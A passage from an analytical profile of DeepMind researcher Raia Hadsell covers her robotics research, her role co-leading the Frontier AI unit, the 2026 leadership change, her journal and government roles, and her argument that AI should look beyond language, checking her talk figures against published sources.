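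This is a good answer to the criticism that the effect is fragile but a weaker one to the main objection, since both sides now agree that the grid pattern depends on how the network must report its position. To explain real grid cells, researchers would also have to show that the brain works under the same conditions. The 2018 paper still shows that grid-like units can be useful to a program that has them, but not that navigation requires them.

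### Robots

Hadsell's job titles put her in charge of robotics at DeepMind from about 2021, but she had started researching robots there earlier. Chivers explained in IEEE Spectrum why methods that work in games are hard to use on robots. An image-recognition system can get its first million pictures wrong without harm, but a two-legged robot that falls over the first thousand times it tries to walk will be badly dented, if not worse.

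One solution is to let the robot make its mistakes in a simulation. But simulated camera images never look quite like real ones, and simulated motors don't behave quite like real ones. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (2016), Rusu, Večerík and colleagues used progressive networks to overcome these differences. The network's first column learned in simulation to reach for a target with a robot arm, using only images. The team then trained a second column on the real arm.

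The second column learned the task in about 60,000 steps on the real arm, while the first had needed tens of millions in simulation. When the team instead kept training the simulation-trained network on the real arm, it did not reach the same score. Reaching for a target is about the simplest thing an arm can do, so the experiment showed that the transfer worked but not whether it would work for harder tasks. Hadsell was listed last of the six authors.

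RoboCat (2023) was much more ambitious. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues trained one network on data from several kinds of robot arm, both real and simulated, doing hundreds of tasks. A user gives it a task by showing it a picture of the result they want.

1. People collect between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of the task, usually by controlling the arm themselves.
2. The team trains a copy of RoboCat on those demonstrations.
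3. The copy practises the task about 10,000 times and records what happens.
4. The demonstrations and the practice data both go into the training set for the next version of RoboCat.

According to DeepMind's announcement, the first version of RoboCat succeeded 36 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and a later version more than doubled that rate. The later version had trained on a wider range of tasks, so the gain can't all be credited to practice. RoboCat had trained only on arms with two-fingered grippers, but after 1,000 demonstrations it could pick up gears using an arm with a three-fingered gripper 86 per cent of the time.

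In the football project, the learning took place in simulation. In *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning* (*Science Robotics*, 2024), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used a commercial humanoid about half a metre tall. They first trained separate networks to get up from the ground and to score goals. They then combined both skills in a single network by distillation, the copying method that Hadsell had worked on in 2015, and had that network play one-on-one against earlier versions of itself. During training they varied the simulated robot's physical properties and randomly shoved it, so that the network could control a real robot that didn't quite match the simulation.

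The network then ran on the real robots without further training. Compared with a hand-written controller, it walked 181 per cent faster, turned 302 per cent faster, kicked the ball 34 per cent faster and took 63 per cent less time to get up. In the main experiments, though, the robots relied on a motion-capture system around the pitch, not their own cameras, to locate the ball and everything else.

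Both papers list Hadsell, Francesco Nori and Nicolas Heess as their last three authors. Each paper has dozens of authors, and Hadsell was a director or a vice president when they came out, so she probably oversaw the research. Air Street Press lists both projects as her work but doesn't say what she did on them.

*The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026), Air Street Press' account of her June talk, reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind's models could pick out objects in a cluttered scene, plan a task and turn the plan into movements. It adds that they could get Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to read a small gauge by magnifying the dial.

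### The Frontier AI unit

Hadsell has described her job as a vice president in two ways. In her 2024 biography for ICLR, she wrote that she oversaw strategy for DeepMind's "exploratory research efforts", with teams working on questions "that today's techniques cannot answer". In the 2026 biography on MIT Technology Review's site, the aim is to turn "pioneering ideas into the next generation of products and future technologies". Only the later description mentions products, though the research itself may not have changed much.

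The unit's projects include weather forecasting, embedding models, simulated worlds and robots. Air Street Press also lists Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, two of Google's language models, among her recent work. Technical reports on such models can have hundreds or thousands of authors, so her name on them is weak evidence that she contributed much to the models.

In her April 2026 talk, Hadsell put the unit's size at about 1,200 scientists and engineers in 10 labs. Air Street Press, which hosted her in June, gave roughly a thousand researchers and engineers and about a hundred projects. Both are round numbers and could easily describe the same unit. The first works out to about 120 people per lab and the second to about 10 per project, so an average project is about the size of the whole team she led in the Nesta profile. YouTube Research's *Frontier AI and the Future of Intelligence* (2026), a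 set of notes on the April talk, describes her as running all 1,200 people but omits the unit's other leader.

Her memories of the early company vary in the same way. She told the April audience that DeepMind was "a small group of 30, 40 people" when she joined, while her biographies describe a 50-person startup that Google had just bought. She also said she had been there for almost 13 years, but it would have been just over 12 counting from early 2014, the date in her biographies. These are small slips or roundings, and the written biographies are the better guide to the date. By any of these figures, the unit she helps lead is now at least about 20 times the size of the company she joined.

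### The change at the top

On 5 August 2026, Google changed the leadership above her. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini, the Gemini app and "Frontier AI research", presumably the unit Hadsell co-leads.

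The company was going through a difficult time. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with several colleagues. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the next large Gemini model was months late, and that Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* also described discontent among employees.

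Hadsell already knew the new head, Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with her on the off-road robot at NYU. In a memo published at the time of the merger, Google DeepMind (2023) already had a research leadership team reporting to him. But his priorities could still affect her unit. In his own note to staff, which Axios quoted, he wrote that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the company's plans for Gemini. Much of the work Hadsell presents in public, such as weather forecasting, is not closely related to those plans.

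Her own role does not seem to have changed. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention her in their messages. MIT Technology Review's site still listed her as a vice president and co-leader of Frontier AI in mid-August, as did AI Engineer's speaker page, *Raia Hadsell*, in late October. Conference hosts don't always update their pages, so this is reasonable evidence but not proof that she kept the job.

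## What public roles has she held, and what does she say about AI?

Alongside her job, Hadsell has done a lot of work for other researchers, such as editing, chairing and sitting on boards. More recently, she took a small post with the British government.

### A journal without a test of importance

In December 2021, Hadsell, Hugo Larochelle and Kyunghyun Cho announced *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an open journal. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which receive thousands of papers at a single deadline. The founders said rapid growth had strained this system, crashing review websites and overcrowding poster halls. Researchers also complained that the top conferences were too exclusive, took too long to decide and often failed to highlight the best work.

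A conference reviewer usually has to judge whether a paper is significant enough to accept. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* instead require accurate and convincing evidence for the claims, and findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. If the claims go further than the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should accept a paper that meets the criteria even if its contribution is modest.

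Reviewers probably find it easier to agree on whether evidence supports a claim than on whether the claim will matter in five years. But if reviewers don't judge importance, readers get less help deciding what to read. So the founders created certifications, which are labels given to some accepted papers. Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) explained in *TMLR is now accepting submissions* that a "Featured" certification is roughly equivalent to being chosen to give a talk at a top conference. Editors still judge importance, but only after they have decided to publish a paper.

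Authors can submit at any time of year. Reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, and the reviews appear on a public website. When the journal launched in March 2022, it had more than 150 action editors, who manage the reviews, and more than 1,500 reviewers. The founders calculated that they could handle 150 submissions a month with this group, and said they would temporarily close the journal to new papers rather than overload anyone. By December 2024 submissions had reached about that rate, but the journal then had 418 action editors, according to Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*. The journal published more than 900 papers that year.

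TMLR announced on 12 January 2024 that Naila Murray was replacing Hadsell as an editor-in-chief. Hadsell remains on the advisory board, according to the journal's website. The biography for her ICLR keynote four months after the announcement still gave her the title of editor-in-chief, and so did Air Street Press in 2026. The biography for her undated CERN talk, *Frontier of Intelligence*, calls her the journal's "first Editor-in-Chief", although she shared the job with Larochelle and Cho from the start.

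### Conferences, boards and fellowships

In November 2021, Hadsell was general chair of the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), an annual meeting for researchers who apply machine learning to robots. She and the other organisers spent ten months planning an event in London that people could attend in person or online. It took place just before the Omicron variant of Covid spread through the city.

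She also joined the executive boards of CoRL and Women in Machine Learning, an organisation that supports women in the field through workshops and mentoring. Air Street Press described her as a current member of both boards in 2026, but Hadsell had already referred to her Women in Machine Learning role in the past tense in 2024. Her 2026 biography says only that she has "had the honor" of sitting on both boards, so she may have left CoRL's as well.

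Hadsell is a fellow of ELLIS, a network that connects machine learning researchers across Europe. She was also a founding organiser of NAISys, a meeting where neuroscientists and AI researchers look for ideas they can share. The meeting fits her research, since elastic weight consolidation and the work on grid cells both drew on neuroscience. In 2024 she also listed herself as an adviser to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

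### Two days a year for the government

On 20 November 2025 the British government named Hadsell, the economist Simon Johnson and Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the bank Monzo, as AI Ambassadors. According to its press release, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, Johnson would help public services and businesses adopt AI, Blomfield would support start-ups, and Hadsell would "champion the UK's place at the forefront of AI innovation and security". The next day the AI minister, Narayan (2025), described her role in the same words in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*.

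Hadsell's appointment commits her to two days a year from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Ian Murray (2025), *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. That was the smallest commitment of any current appointment on his list. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, had 26 days a year. Murray was also asked about pay but gave no figures.

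Air Street Press wrote that Hadsell "chairs peer review panels for national AI research initiatives" as ambassador. The government's press release, letter and parliamentary answer don't mention any panels, and the role's two days a year would leave little time for them. She had earlier been a panellist for the Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, a publicly funded British scheme, so Air Street Press may have confused that work with the ambassador role. In her April 2026 talk, Hadsell said that as ambassador she helped government, universities and industry "bridge those gaps".

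It is unclear whether the government renewed her term when it ran out in November 2026. Four months earlier, the government had broken up the department that appointed her. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Digital services went to the culture department, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The ambassadors would fit best in the Cabinet Office, but the fact sheet doesn't specify who is responsible for them.

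### What she thinks the field is missing

In the abstract of her May 2024 ICLR keynote, Hadsell wrote that AI had "yet to hit the ceiling of scaling dividends", meaning that models were still improving as they got larger and trained on more data. She promised "unexpected truths" about the path to AGI, and argued that lessons from the field's past, including reinforcement learning and the use of neural networks in science, should guide what came next. That October, she gave a talk at TEDAI Vienna on AI breakthroughs "we've overlooked", using the examples of predicting how proteins fold and where hurricanes go.

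She made the argument more bluntly in a June 2026 talk. According to Air Street Press, she said the most important thing DeepMind has learned is that a large model trained on enough data from a complex system will learn the system's underlying patterns. Language is one such system, and so are weather, biology and physical movement. She considers it a waste that almost all of the field's attention goes to language.

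In April, Hadsell explained how her unit chooses what to work on. It looks for "root nodes", deep unsolved problems whose solution would make many others easier, and tries not to "waste time on the leaves". The aim is sensible, but it is hard to know in advance which problems are roots. Her weather research, for example, began when a scientist at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, asked whether AI could predict rainfall better than physics-based models. This practical question from a user only later led to models of the whole atmosphere.

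She illustrated the April talk with three projects that are "not directly language models".

### Gemini Embedding 2

Hadsell wants neural networks to share a property of some neurons in the human brain, which respond to one particular person whether the cue is a photograph, a voice or a written name. Neuroscientists call these neurons Jennifer Aniston cells, after the actress featured in a well-known experiment. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turns text, images, video, audio and documents into embeddings in a single shared space, so a user can find a matching video clip by writing a question. The model uses the same principle of comparison as Hadsell's doctoral research.

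Gemini Embedding 2 handles all its kinds of input in one network. Older systems often used a separate network for each kind and then tried to line up the results, which can lose information.

Its embeddings also work at several lengths. Training puts the most useful information first, so the first 256 numbers form a rough but usable embedding on their own. If the full embedding has 3,000 numbers, a search through a million documents can compare only the first 256 numbers of each, using about a twelfth of the computation, and then use all 3,000 to rank the best 20. If the rough comparison leaves out the right document, the second step can't bring it back.

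This project only weakly supports the idea of looking beyond language, since Google built the model from Gemini. It does show that a language model's knowledge can be useful for something other than writing.

### Weather

DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict the weather from about 40 years of global weather records, whereas conventional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves. It represents the atmosphere as a mesh of connected points around the Earth, and each point exchanges information with its neighbours. GraphCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, then uses that prediction to predict the following state, and so on.

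Hadsell's main example was Hurricane Lee. GraphCast predicted nine days ahead where the storm would reach Nova Scotia, three days earlier than the best physics-based models. The extra time is valuable to people in a hurricane's path, but this was one storm, and she presumably picked it because the model did well. The GraphCast paper, cited by YouTube Research, offers better evidence because its comparison is broader. The model beat the leading conventional forecast on more than 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

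GraphCast gives a single forecast, but small differences in today's weather can grow into large ones within days. Its successor, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. If 5 of 50 forecasts show a storm hitting a city, the forecaster can put the risk at roughly 10 per cent, whereas a single forecast might miss the storm entirely.

The researchers trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. They compared it with ENS, the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,320 targets. Each target was a combination of a variable and a lead time, such as temperature at a certain height five days ahead. GenCast was more accurate than ENS on 97.2 per cent of the targets. This figure doesn't measure how often GenCast's forecasts were right or how large the improvement was on each target.

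Hadsell also said that GenCast could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. Eight minutes is the time for one possible future, so an ensemble of 50 would take one chip 400 minutes, or 50 chips eight minutes. Either way, that is little computation compared with hours on a supercomputer.

The table lists these and other figures from her April talk that differ from the published ones. Most of the corrections come from the conference's written version of the talk, and the number of GraphCast variables comes from YouTube Research.

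| Subject | What she said | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest video for Gemini Embedding 2 | 128 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Longest document | A full PDF | A PDF of up to six pages |
| GraphCast's range | Up to 15 days | 10 days |
| Variables GraphCast predicts | About 100 | 227 |
| Date of Hurricane Lee | Late 2024 | September 2023 |
| GenCast's accuracy | Better on 97% of 1,300 forecasts | Better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets |
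| GenCast's eight minutes | One 15-day forecast | One member of a 15-day ensemble |

None of the slips changes her argument, and one of them undersells the research.

The newest model, FGN, trains directly on the features of cyclones, such as their path, wind speed and the formation of an eye. Earlier systems predicted the weather first, then searched the forecast for cyclones. Hadsell said the US National Hurricane Center had already used FGN, but she didn't say whether the center used it routinely. YouTube Research calls the model operational in one place and experimental in another.

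### The Genie worlds

A world model predicts how someone's actions will change an environment. DeepMind's first Genie produced simple two-dimensional games that lasted a few seconds. Genie 2 produced three-dimensional worlds but responded too slowly for normal play. With Genie 3, a user can type a description of a scene, such as a muddy lane in Kent, and then walk through it in real time.

Hadsell's favourite test of Genie 3's memory uses an origami lizard in an origami world. She runs in one direction for a minute, then turns round and runs back to see whether everything is still where it was. Genie 3 passes, though DeepMind claimed only a few minutes of consistency when it announced the model. Users can also change a world while they are inside it. Hadsell suggested a game in which one player alters another's surroundings without warning, and lessons in which pupils enter the thing they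 are studying. In June she gave the example of following a red blood cell around the body. The model would be given a textbook chapter to keep it on the subject.

DeepMind's larger purpose for world models is to train AI agents. Air Street Press reports Hadsell's view that better agents come from better environments, and that the company sees world models as central to the path to AGI because they offer an unlimited supply of places to practise. World models could also help train robots, because they can generate new examples, whereas collecting data by having people control robot arms is slow and expensive. Hadsell said that people can't tell the simulated robot recordings from the real ones, but a recording can look right and still get the weight of a cup or the friction of a floor wrong. A better test would be whether robots trained on the simulated recordings can do more in the real world,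 and the account of her talk gives no figures for that.

### Is she right about language?

The weather models are the best evidence for her view. They use no text, the atmosphere is extremely complicated, and anyone can check a forecast against what happened. A model that learned only from records beat a system built on decades of physics on nearly every target. The same approach probably works for other systems too. Some information also can't be learned from any amount of text, such as tomorrow's air pressure over the Atlantic.

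But weather is an unusually favourable case, because meteorologists have kept detailed global records for decades. According to Air Street Press's summary, she argued that "the data already exists" for these richer systems. This contradicts her description, in the same talk, of how hard it is to collect enough data for robots.

Her examples also depend on language models more than her theme suggests. Gemini Embedding 2 comes from Gemini, users control Genie by typing, and the model that plans for DeepMind's robots is another version of Gemini. Perhaps language is the best foundation for everything else, because people have written down so much of what they know about the world. If so, the attention it gets is not such a waste. A weather model is valuable in itself, but it can only forecast the weather, and it's not obvious how that brings AGI closer.

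Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would agree with only part of her argument. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from real experience. If they are right, an agent trained in Genie would also learn Genie's mistakes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, and Hadsell helps lead the unit that builds the models she is promoting.

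She seems right that other systems deserve more attention, and the weather results alone would justify it. The claim that generated worlds will lead to general intelligence is much more speculative.

### Responsibility and risk

When Hadsell talks about responsibility, she mostly means choosing worthwhile problems. In April, she said she took seriously DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, and explained that "we want to solve problems that are worth solving". She added that it was important to think about how people change as well as the technology. In the government's press release about the ambassadors, she spoke of better education, health and scientific discovery but did not mention security, which was half of her brief.

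She has raised ethics more directly at least once, in a 20-minute talk at Women of Silicon Roundabout, a technology conference in London, in 2018. The talk was about her background and her navigation research. By her own summary, she also touched on why ethical AI matters and on the dangers of what she called "Pink Science", presumably attempts to interest girls in science by making it pink. She didn't explain in the summary what she thought ethical AI required.

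In her CERN abstract, Hadsell wrote that AI had created new ways to understand the physical world but also raised "important questions about the methods, the results, and the changing roles of scientists". GenCast is a good example, because it can beat a physics-based forecast without giving scientists an explanation of why the weather behaves as it does.

In the April transcript, the published account of the June talk, and her abstracts and biographies, Hadsell does not say whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it. She may well have discussed both elsewhere. Google DeepMind has its own positions on both, but they are not evidence of what she thinks.
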